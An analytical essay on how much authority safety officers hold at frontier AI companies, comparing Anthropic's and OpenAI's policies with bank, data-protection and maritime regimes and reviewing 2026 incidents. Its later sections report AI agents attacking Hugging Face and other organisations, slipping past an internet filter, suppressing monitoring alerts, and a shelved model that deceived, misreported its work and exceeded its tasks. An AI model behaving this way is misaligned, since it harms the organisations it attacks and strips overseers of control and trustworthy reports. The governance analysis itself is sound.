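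### What does New York require of a cybersecurity officer?

The New York Department of Financial Services will administer the RAISE Act, and it already regulates a similar post at banks and insurers. Since 2017, section 500.4 of its cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR 500, has required each company to designate a chief information security officer to oversee and implement its cybersecurity programme and enforce its cybersecurity policy. The officer may work for an affiliate or an outside supplier, but the company remains responsible and must have a senior member of its own staff oversee the supplier.

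The department amended the regulation in November 2023. An earlier draft would have required the officer to have adequate authority to manage the risks, including the ability to direct sufficient resources. This requirement was much like the rule on empowerment that Illinois auditors will have to apply. The final text drops it and instead requires the board, or whichever body governs the company, to confirm that management has allocated sufficient resources.

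This may be the more realistic arrangement, because a security officer rarely controls a whole bank's budget. But directors who approve the budget once a year may not know what it fails to cover. The regulation partly addresses this by requiring the officer to report to them in writing at least once a year, and promptly in the event of a serious incident or a major change to the programme. The regulation doesn't give the officer stop authority or protection from removal.

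Her signature gives her the most leverage. Each April, she and the company's highest-ranking executive must both sign either a certification that the company materially complied during the previous year or an acknowledgement that it did not. If she refuses to certify, the chief executive cannot certify alone. The effect of this requirement on attacks is as hard to measure as the effect of the designated person ashore, because the regulation also requires technical measures such as encryption and security testing.

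### Which of the six powers do these rules grant?

None of the five regimes gives its officer the right to stop the company's work. Lawmakers have been more willing to guarantee that someone hears the officer's concerns.

| Power | UK senior managers | US bank chief risk officer | EU data protection officer | Designated person ashore | New York security officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Not granted, but liability is a reason to demand it | Implied by the duty to monitor | Yes | Implied by the duty to monitor | Implied by the duty to report |
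| Route to the board | Depends on the post | Yes, to the risk committee | Yes, to the highest management level | Yes, to the highest management level | Yes, in writing every year |
| Stop authority | No | No | No | No; the ship's master has it | No |
| Staff, budget and compute | No | Not specified | Yes, the resources she needs | She must make sure ships have adequate resources | The board confirms that resources are sufficient |
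| Independence from product targets | Partly, through deferred bonuses | Partly, through rules on her pay | Yes | No | No |
| Protection from removal | No | No, though EU banking law requires board approval | Yes, for doing the job | No | No |

### What could carry over to AI companies?

Written responsibilities would transfer most easily to AI companies. A company could adopt Statements of Responsibilities next month, because they need no technical standard or inspector. They would work best if the head of product had one as well as the safety officer. UK regulators plan to keep these statements while cutting much else. The GDPR's rules on instructions, dismissal and conflicts of interest would also transfer easily, because a court can apply them without knowing how to test a model.

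The finding on bank risk officers may partly apply to AI companies. It suggests that rank, pay and an active board committee are better signs of a risk officer's authority than her title. But a bank's risk officer works with measures that the industry has refined for decades, such as limits on trading losses, and can show that a desk has exceeded its limit. An AI safety officer whose evidence is that a model failed a test in 9 of 30 attempts will often find it harder to make her case, even with the same rank and pay.

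Personal liability depends on agreed standards. A regulator can judge whether a banker took reasonable steps because there is an established idea of how a careful banker behaves. There is much less agreement about what a careful AI developer does before a release. The UK already faces this problem with banks that use AI. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) summarises the Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance published in July 2026. None of the responses to the review argued for changing the accountability model, but the review found that the model comes under strain as systems become more autonomous. If people only monitor a system that acts by itself, the accountable person may be clearly identified but find it difficult to show that she had meaningful control.

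The review also calls the UK regime an important check on firms that put growth above everything else and treat penalties as an acceptable business expense. The Illinois Act's fines are small enough for the largest developers to treat them this way, and the Act does not impose personal liability as another deterrent. Adding personal liability before standards exist would be risky, because an officer could not know in advance which steps a court would find reasonable.

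Some regimes in other industries rely on inspectors and licences that AI law lacks. British supervisors meet banks regularly and can refuse to approve a senior manager. A ship needs safety certificates to trade, and port inspectors can detain it. In Illinois, a developer needs no licence to train or release a model, nobody approves its safety officer, and an auditor visits once a year. The yearly audit could do some of a supervisor's work, but a bank's supervisor who finds a problem can return a month later to check whether the named manager has fixed it.

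Researchers will also struggle to repeat the bank study on AI companies. Ellul and Yerramilli studied 74 banks and could estimate each one's risk from market data. The Illinois Act covers perhaps a dozen developers, and catastrophes are too rare for statistical comparison. A study of their safety officers would have to look at more frequent events, such as how often an officer asked for a delay and how the company responded.

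## Who holds these roles at AI companies, and what may they decide?

Anthropic has a safety officer who decides with the chief executive whether a model is safe enough to release. At OpenAI, senior safety staff advise on that decision, but the chief executive or someone he chooses makes it. Neither company's main safety policy protects these people from losing their posts if they object to a release.

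The policies change often. Anthropic (2026) lists four versions of its own policy between February and May 2026, and a fifth followed in July. An auditor checking what an officer could do on a particular day has to find the version in force that day.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

In the first version of its safety policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer. It was the first company to publish such a policy, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance.

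Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, makes the officer responsible for implementing the policy. The officer's duties include:

- approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments;
- overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether it allocates sufficient resources;
- deciding how to interpret the policy when its meaning is unclear;
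- receiving and dealing with reports that someone has broken it;
- checking major contracts against it;
- proposing changes to it.

On paper, this is real authority. The first duty lets the officer make a decision on which many companies would let them only comment. The policy also leaves a lot to the officer's judgment. GovAI notes that the original version committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Under the current version, the decision mostly depends on whether a model's benefits justify its risks, so it matters more who makes that judgment.

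The July policy does not name the holder of the post. In October 2024, Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, would take it over. A chief science officer helps run the research that produces the models, so Kaplan is in the first line of the three lines model and approves work he helped to lead.

Anthropic has signed the EU code. If Kaplan still holds the post, the company would need to give the monitoring role to someone outside research to qualify for the code's presumption of compliance.

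The officer also approves releases, interprets the rules for them and receives complaints about broken rules, so they could end up judging a complaint about their own decision. To guard against this, Anthropic also lets staff report to at least one executive who does not work under the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one of the available recipients must be a director.

### What if the officer and the chief executive disagree?

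Anthropic's policy states that the chief executive and the officer make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to release or develop models. It does not state what happens if they disagree about whether to release a model.

It seems that both must agree, because the assessment goes to both for approval and approving releases is one of the officer's listed duties. If so, the officer has a stronger veto than the safety officer at the hypothetical company Birch, whose chief executive can override her in writing.

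But the policy could also mean that the officer and the chief executive decide together, and that the chief executive prevails if they disagree. It does not specify whom the officer reports to. Anthropic commits to keeping the post but not the person in it, so a chief executive who wanted a different decision could presumably replace the officer.

That would be awkward if the officer is a co-founder, as Kaplan is. He would be hard to sideline quietly, and he belongs to the group that holds most of the votes on general shareholder matters. A successor hired from outside would have the same formal duties but far less standing, so an auditor should be careful not to mistake the officer's personal influence for the authority of the post.

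### A release decision at Anthropic

Suppose Anthropic got the test result from Alder and Birch, in which a new model gave expert-level help with a pathogen in 9 of 30 attempts. The policy's most detailed procedure concerns Risk Reports, which assess the company's models and explain why it thinks their benefits justify their risks. If the result arrived while staff were preparing a report, it would go through these steps:

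1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risk and draft the report. They have to document the test results and how well the safeguards work.
2. Other staff comment on weaknesses in the draft, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders as well. Everyone involved so far is advising.
3. The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the officer. Here the officer decides, and could presumably refuse approval until someone has run a larger test on the current safety filter.
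4. If they approve, they promptly send the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust their decision, the report and the internal comments. The trust is a separate body that elects most of the directors.

The officer's approval is not enough if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", meaning that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. In that case, the board and the trust must also explicitly approve the report.

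The policy does not specify who judges whether marginal risk plays a "major role" in a decision. Since the officer interprets the policy, the officer might decide whether the board gets a vote. Directors could object to that interpretation after reading the report, but under the normal procedure they read the report after the decision.

Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each release. Each report covers models released up to a cut-off date, which can be 30 days before publication, so a model released the day after the cut-off might not appear in a Risk Report for about seven months. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis sooner if the model is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. Its system cards, which document individual models, provide some information in the meantime.

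The policy offers little procedure for handling a test result that arrives two days before a launch. The officer approves "relevant" release decisions, but the policy sets no deadline for telling the officer about a bad test and does not expressly give the officer a right to the raw transcripts. Testers can use the reporting channel if they think the launch would break the policy, but if they only find the result worrying, they have no sure way to get it to the officer in time.

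### Who checks the officer's decisions?

Anthropic shares the full Risk Report with at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. An officer who approved a report that left out the 9 failures would have to expect some readers to know about them. Sharing the report this widely may be one of the policy's more useful checks, but it works only if the recipients include the people who ran the tests.

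Anthropic must get an outside review of a report if it covers a model that can automate AI research to a specified degree and omits information that an outside researcher would consider important. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each decide that the omitted information is that important. The trust can also request a review of any report, and it must approve the company's choice of reviewers.

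The reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, so they may reach their conclusions well after the company has released the model. Anthropic says it will try to get reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report, but it has not yet committed to this.

About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. This check could catch lapses like one Anthropic reported in 2024, when it finished a round of tests three days late. But it covers only procedure, so it would not catch an officer who followed every step and approved a dangerous model.

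### What can Anthropic's board and trust do?

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial interest in the company. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

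The trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to replace directors, who could then replace him. This indirect power could matter a great deal in a long dispute about the company's direction, but it does not help an officer who wants to stop a launch in two days.

The trust's control over the board may also be limited. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He adds that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

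The trust's membership partly supports his argument. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, identifies the trust's chair as Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader. The other trustees include former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, national security expert Richard Fontaine, and physicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. People with these backgrounds can ask good questions about a risk assessment, but they depend on others to find the flaws in a test.

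The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Drug companies have long experience of holding products back until they pass safety trials. The July policy does not mention the committee, and under it Risk Reports go to the whole board. The committee could still become the one that the White House accord requires.

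The board also gets quarterly updates on reports that staff have broken the policy, and prompt notice if a report proves correct and involves a material safety risk. The policy gives the officer no right to meet the directors without the chief executive, though in practice an officer who is also a co-founder can probably call a director at any time.

The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, which need the board's approval after consultation with the trust. The chief executive therefore can't remove the officer's approval duty on his own, so the post has some protection that the person holding it doesn't.

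### Who advises and who decides at OpenAI?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) has a Safety Advisory Group made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group oversees the framework and, in an advisory role, recommends what safeguards a model needs.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the group can recommend approving a release, running more tests or strengthening protections. These recommendations go to "OpenAI Leadership for final decisions". The framework defines leadership as the chief executive or someone he designates, so a launch can go ahead against the group's advice.

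The Head of Preparedness, who holds a separate post, does much of the work behind that advice. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reports that a December 2025 job listing made the holder responsible for the framework's technical strategy and execution. The duties are to find dangerous capabilities and guide how the company reduces the risks. They resemble those of Anthropic's officer, except that the Head of Preparedness does not approve releases.

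It is less clear who leads this work now. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split its preparedness team's work among existing teams. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who denied that the company had disbanded the team. The spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

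Both accounts could be true. Each specialist may know their own field better than a single preparedness chief would, and the company has one senior person, Jain, to ask about all of these fields. But her title does not show whether she has taken on the duties in the job listing. An auditor would need a document that assigns those duties to her or to someone else.

OpenAI may also change the decision procedure. It was preparing another version of the framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A new version could give the advisory group a binding vote or weaken its role.

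### A release decision at OpenAI

Now suppose that OpenAI's testers got the result of 9 failures in 30 attempts. Under the 2025 framework, the decision would go roughly as follows:

1. Staff determine how capable the model is. One that could amplify existing routes to severe harm has "High" capability, and expert-level help with a dangerous pathogen would probably qualify.
2. The company may not release such a model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. Staff therefore put together evidence on the safeguards, including the failures.
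3. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. With only 30 attempts on an older filter, it would probably ask for more testing. It is still only advising.
4. The chief executive, or the person he has designated, decides whether to release the model.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

If the model reached the higher "Critical" level, where it could create entirely new routes to severe harm, the framework would also require safeguards during development. The group would then have a reason to advise on the model before anyone had planned a release.

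Anthropic's policy has no equivalent to the last step in OpenAI's. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that this committee, chaired by Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. The power to stop a model therefore sits with directors, who are harder to dismiss than employees. But directors learn about the tests from the company's managers, so they can't delay a launch over a result they haven't seen.

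Anthropic's arrangement is better if the safety officer is well informed and willing to refuse, because the officer doesn't have to persuade anyone else to act on the refusal. OpenAI's is better if the safety staff are too close to the product teams to object, as long as the committee learns of the problems.

A board's formal power can also be hard to use. OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned four days later after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, notes that most of the directors who had removed him then left. Delaying one model is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, but a director considering a delay would probably remember what happened.

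### Policies for the public and documents for regulators

The framework that state law makes binding may not be either of these policies. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and addresses the requirements of laws such as California's SB 53 in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU code. The new framework applies relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework, which also contains internal practices that go beyond legal requirements.

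So a power that an officer has under the voluntary policy may not be enforceable. If Anthropic released a model without its officer's approval, it would break its own policy, but California could fine it for breaking its framework only if that framework also required the approval. An auditor should compare the two documents and ask about any power that appears in only one of them.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

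Google DeepMind has relied on committees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, when a model came close to a dangerous capability, the company submitted its response plan to bodies such as the AGI Safety Council for approval. Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist, led that council in 2025. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, co-chaired another of these bodies, the Responsibility and Safety Council.

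These councils had more authority than OpenAI's advisory group, because they approved plans instead of recommending them. But a council makes it harder to tell which members objected or gave in, unless its minutes record how each member voted. The councils' leaders were also senior executives responsible for the company's research or operations, so they had some of the same conflict as a chief science officer who approves models.

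xAI's risk management framework of 2025 took a different approach and used "risk owners", employees responsible for particular risks. This makes it easier to find the person who should have acted on a warning about, say, biological weapons. It doesn't by itself show that the owner could have stopped a launch.

Meta committed in its February 2025 Frontier AI Framework to stop developing a model if its risk reached a "critical" level and the company could not reduce it. Like the EU code, this commitment binds the company but gives no officer the power to enforce it.

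Those documents date from 2025, so the companies may have reassigned these roles since. Google and xAI have another reason to define the roles, because both signed the safety chapter of the EU code, as Kodama and Chen note. But they can send the AI Office an unredacted framework without publishing all of it.

### Which of the six powers do the policies grant?

The table compares Anthropic's policy of July 2026 with OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and the powers OpenAI has announced for its board committee. "Not stated" means that these sources do not mention the power. The person may still have it through an employment contract, a committee charter or habit, so an auditor should ask for any such contract or charter before concluding that the power is missing.

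| Power | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |
|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Receives Risk Reports and internal comments; a right to raw test results is not stated | Reviews the evidence on safeguards |
| Route to the board | Sends decisions and reports to the board with the chief executive; private meetings are not stated | The board's committee can review decisions; private meetings are not stated |
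| Stop authority | Approves releases with the chief executive; what happens if they disagree is not stated | None; it recommends, and leadership decides. The board's committee can delay a release |
| Staff, budget and compute | Oversees whether the company allocates sufficient resources; a reserved amount is not stated | Leadership is responsible for resources; a reserved amount is not stated |
| Independence from product targets | Not stated | Not stated |
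| Protection from removal | The company must keep the post; protection for its holder is not stated | Not stated |

The gaps are mostly in the last two rows, which matter most when an officer wants to delay a profitable launch. The officer at Anthropic is a co-founder and may have an additional conflict of interest, since co-founders normally own a large stake in the company. Deferred bonuses like those British banks use would do little to reduce that conflict. The trustees are better placed because they are supposed to have no financial interest, but they approve a Risk Report only in the marginal-risk case.

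Companies could fill some of these gaps by adding a few sentences to their policies. Anthropic could state that a release needs both approvals and that only the board may remove the officer. OpenAI could require its leadership to tell the board's committee in writing whenever it rejects the advisory group's recommendation. Neither change would require a new team or more testing.

### How do outside ratings score these arrangements?

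SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores companies' risk management from their published frameworks. Risk governance is one of its four categories, alongside identifying, analysing and reducing risks. The governance criteria include whether someone is responsible for each risk and whether anyone inside the company can challenge decisions. In its July 2025 ratings, Anthropic scored 35% overall, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%.

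The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader, and a panel of experts grades companies on public information and their answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C, while Meta and xAI were in the D range. One of its six categories, governance and accountability, covers company structure and whistleblowing. The July 2025 edition credited OpenAI as the only company that had published its full whistleblowing policy.

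These scores are a better guide to what companies have disclosed than to what their safety officers can do. If Birch had never published its officer's right to hold a release, SaferAI could not have given it credit for that right, even if she used it every month. Alder could raise its score by publishing an impressive organisation chart. Publication still has some value, because outsiders can hold a company to a promise only if they have read it.

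Google DeepMind objected to the ratings in July 2025, when a spokesperson told the Guardian that the reports did not take into account all of the company's safety efforts. That may well be right, but outsiders can't credit a company for arrangements they can't check.

Both sets of scores also predate Anthropic's policy rewrite in February 2026 and OpenAI's reorganisation that summer. The two-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in SaferAI's ratings is too small to show which company gives its safety staff more authority, especially because Anthropic has an officer who approves releases, while OpenAI has a board committee that can delay them.

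## Have safety staff been able to use their authority?

No public case clearly shows a safety officer at a leading AI company stopping a model that the company's commercial leaders wanted to release. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work in 2026, but mostly after their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and it is unclear whose idea the pauses were. There is more evidence of safety staff losing disputes, partly because people who lose them sometimes resign and explain why.

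The same questions apply to each case: who raised the concern, who made the decision, whether the company followed or overruled its safety staff, what the company gave up as a result, and who the source is. A pause is evidence of a safety officer's authority only if she could have imposed it against the wishes of the people responsible for revenue and research. If the chief executive wanted to pause anyway, we can learn little from the pause about the officer's authority.

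### The Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years.

The promise was smaller than it sounds because the amount would not grow with OpenAI's computing power. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. The team would get 20 units over four years, or 5 a year if OpenAI spread them evenly. If the company was using 200 units a year by 2025, the team's share that year would be 2.5%. The announcement also set no yearly schedule, so the team could not easily show that OpenAI had fallen behind.

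In May 2024, Fortune magazine reported that OpenAI had never given the team the promised share and had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Its sources were unnamed people who knew the team's work.

Leike resigned that month, shortly after Sutskever. The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken 'a backseat to shiny products'* quotes his public statement that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI closed the team and moved its work to other research groups. In a short reply that did not mention the 20%, chief executive Sam Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

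Leike's account is fairly strong evidence, because he put his name to it and had seen the shortage himself. But he was explaining his own resignation, which gave him a reason to stress what had gone wrong. His account supports Fortune's report that the team lacked chips, but only OpenAI's usage records could show how much of the 20% the team received.

He complained about resources and priorities, and did not claim to have tried to stop a particular model. The shortage of chips still matters for the authority to stop a model, because a team without chips cannot run the tests that would justify using that authority.

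More safety researchers left OpenAI that year. In August, a spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate" about AI risks was crucial. But when the policy researcher Miles Brundage left that October, Fortune (2024) recalled that Altman had "laid into" board member Helen Toner over a safety paper she had co-written, which implicitly criticised the company. A safety officer who appeals to the board needs directors who can withstand that kind of pressure.

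### Who has held the senior safety posts?

No one can use a safety officer's authority while the post is vacant. An acting officer has a reason to be cautious, because the boss she may need to oppose could decide whether she gets the job permanently.

OpenAI seems to have had no Head of Preparedness for much of 2025. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had left the job by that spring and become an intern on one of the company's healthcare teams, according to the newsletter Obsolete. He described the move as a return to hands-on work, so it was not obviously a protest. A spokesperson said the company had put all governance of preparedness under its Safety Advisory Group, which Sandhini Agarwal chaired. OpenAI advertised Candela's old job that December. The person it hired still held the job in July 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*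 (Chen, 2026).

A larger change came that July, when Johannes Heidecke left after two years as head of safety systems. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the safety teams moved under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. OpenAI had now put its safety organisation under a research lead twice in less than two years.

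When one executive runs both research and safety, safety specialists can work closely with researchers and catch a problem while a model is still in training, and the executive can order a fix without negotiating with another department. But she must also weigh research progress against safety, and may settle the conflict before anyone outside her division hears about it. Under the arrangement that the EU code presumes to be adequate, she could not also be the executive who monitors risk.

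Wired reported Heidecke's exit on July 10. The next day, according to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The handover may have been unrelated to the attack, but an interim head of safety systems had to deal with the aftermath.

OpenAI lost several other people with safety or ethics roles in 2026:

- In February, it closed its Mission Alignment team, whose leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist. He resigned in July, four days before Gizmodo reported Heidecke's exit.
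- Agarwal left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).
- Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left after less than a year, as the Financial Times reported in August.
- David Robinson, who led the safety systems transparency team, reportedly resigned in late September. This report is weaker than the others, because Sputnik's *OpenAI Safety Head David Robinson Resigns* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, repeats other media that relied on unnamed sources.

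These departures don't show that OpenAI overruled anyone, because senior people in AI get attractive offers and some may have been tired. Frequent turnover still weakens a post, since each new officer has to learn who controls the test results and which executives will back her.

Anthropic's safety post may have been more stable. If Jared Kaplan is still its Responsible Scaling Officer, he has outlasted both Candela and Heidecke. Google DeepMind relied on councils in 2025, so one person's departure would have left a smaller gap there but would also have been harder for outsiders to notice.

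### The pauses after the summer's attacks

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until August 28, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI paused again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on September 20 an agent in a training run had got around a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run and then said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

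Anthropic's models had caused incidents too. At the end of July, the company disclosed that they had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks.

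Pausing training for two weeks leaves expensive chips idle or doing less urgent work, and a rival can use the time to catch up. These pauses show that the companies could stop work when they wanted to, and a safety officer could cite them as precedents the next time she asked for a halt.

But the pauses are weak evidence of an officer's authority. A chief executive whose company's agents have attacked another company has his own reasons to pause, including lawsuits, worried customers and the risk of another attack. His safety officer might have demanded the pause or just agreed with it. Anthropic's policy requires its officer to approve relevant development decisions, so the officer may well have taken part in that company's pause, but this doesn't show what would have happened if the chief executive had wanted to continue.

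Stronger evidence would be an officer ordering a halt before any incident, while the head of product was on record as wanting to go ahead. At the hypothetical company Birch, the written hold and the product head's appeal would show this. An equivalent case at OpenAI might have begun in early July if someone responsible for safety had seen agents leaving their test environment and shut down the test over the researchers' objections.

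### Why did OpenAI shelve GPT-6.1 Astra?

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best recent candidate for a case in which a safety team prevailed before a release. The company had planned to launch the model in October 2026 but cancelled the launch on September 28. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in OpenAI's own tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to exceed its authorised tasks.

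Jain, whom press reports by then called head of safety systems, without "interim", explained the decision by saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model performed worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but doesn't identify the evaluations.

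OpenAI wanted Jain, its safety chief, to explain the decision publicly, but that does not show that she made it, since the company's 2025 framework gives safety staff only an advisory role. The company could have issued the same statement if Jain had recommended against the release and Altman had agreed at once, or if the product leaders had fought for the launch and lost. It could also have done so if the product leaders had already given up on the model because customers don't want a coding assistant that misreports its own work.

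It is also hard to judge how much OpenAI gave up by shelving the model. It lost a planned addition to ChatGPT and to Codex, its coding product, and had to announce the news a day before its annual developer conference. However, shelving one model is easier when a company has others to sell. OpenAI had introduced two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before, and a spokesperson said more were coming soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

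Jain also said that OpenAI sets "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. But the attack on Hugging Face came from models that were still in testing, so an officer who could veto only public releases could not have prevented it. According to California's attorney general, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). To deal with such cases, an officer would also need the authority to stop training, testing and internal use.

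### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

Anthropic weakened one basis for ordering a halt before the summer's incidents. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the promise to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

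Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argues that if a careful company stops alone, less careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses some of its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. This argument depends on rivals being close behind and less careful. It is weaker for short delays, because a company that stops for two weeks to fix a filter is unlikely to lose its place in the industry.

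The obvious objection is that a promise to pause would be most useful when rivals are close, because competitive pressure is greatest then. Under the old policy, an officer who found the safeguards were not ready could point to a published promise, and a chief executive who wanted to go ahead would have had to break or change it in public. Now the officer has to argue that the model's risks outweigh its benefits, and the chief executive can reply that a competitor will release something similar next month.

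If the safety officer and the chief executive already had to propose changes together in February, as they do now, the officer probably supported this one. The company therefore does not seem to have overruled its safety officer. An officer can use real authority to loosen a rule as well as to enforce it, and may have good reasons to loosen one.

Even without the old promise, Anthropic paused some of its training environments that summer. In September, chief executive Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, and Altman supported the idea. This fits Anthropic's argument that companies should slow down together, but the officer has no firm rule to rely on when they don't.

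### Three safety researchers lose their jobs

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three researchers who worked on safety and on making models follow human intentions. None of them was a senior safety officer or had a known right to halt a model. Their case matters because a senior safety officer depends on people like them for information, and because it involves two of the six powers: access to information and protection from removal.

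Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI. METR examined OpenAI's records of the attack. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, describes an internal disagreement over METR's access. Korbak worried that METR would see too little, while Glaese wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry, so Korbak got some of what he wanted.

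Glaese's concern was reasonable, because model designs are among the most valuable things an AI company owns. When Anthropic later gave METR "employee-like access", it also excluded "model architectures" from what its staff should share. But Glaese was responsible for both research and safety, so she had to protect the company's secrets and let outsiders check its safety. An officer not responsible for research might have given METR more access.

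The researchers were also concerned that some newer designs could make models more capable while hiding more of their reasoning. Current models write out much of their reasoning, and staff can read it to catch misbehaviour. By August, Balesni and others had written a proposal for companies to agree not to pursue designs that would prevent people from seeing this reasoning. Balesni told the Journal that he had discussed the proposal with a director and a senior executive, so he had at least an informal route to the board.

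On September 1, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's latest model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on the app Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had worked on the METR inquiry. The company fired all three a week later. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the site.

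OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why they were fired. OpenAI said the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). It referred to a "significant breach of trust" and denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. It also told NPR that the three had broken its rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

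Korbak wrote that the company gave him no written explanation and told him he had communicated with METR in the wrong way, although "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said OpenAI fired her over her access to an executive's email, access she had asked the company to remove nearly a year earlier. She added that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

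Outsiders can't tell who is right without the investigation file. OpenAI may have found a serious breach that it cannot describe without revealing more secrets. It may also have enforced its rules more strictly against people who had become inconvenient. It would help to know how OpenAI treated other staff who used disappearing messages for work. Korbak called such messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI said it had not approved Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the firings.

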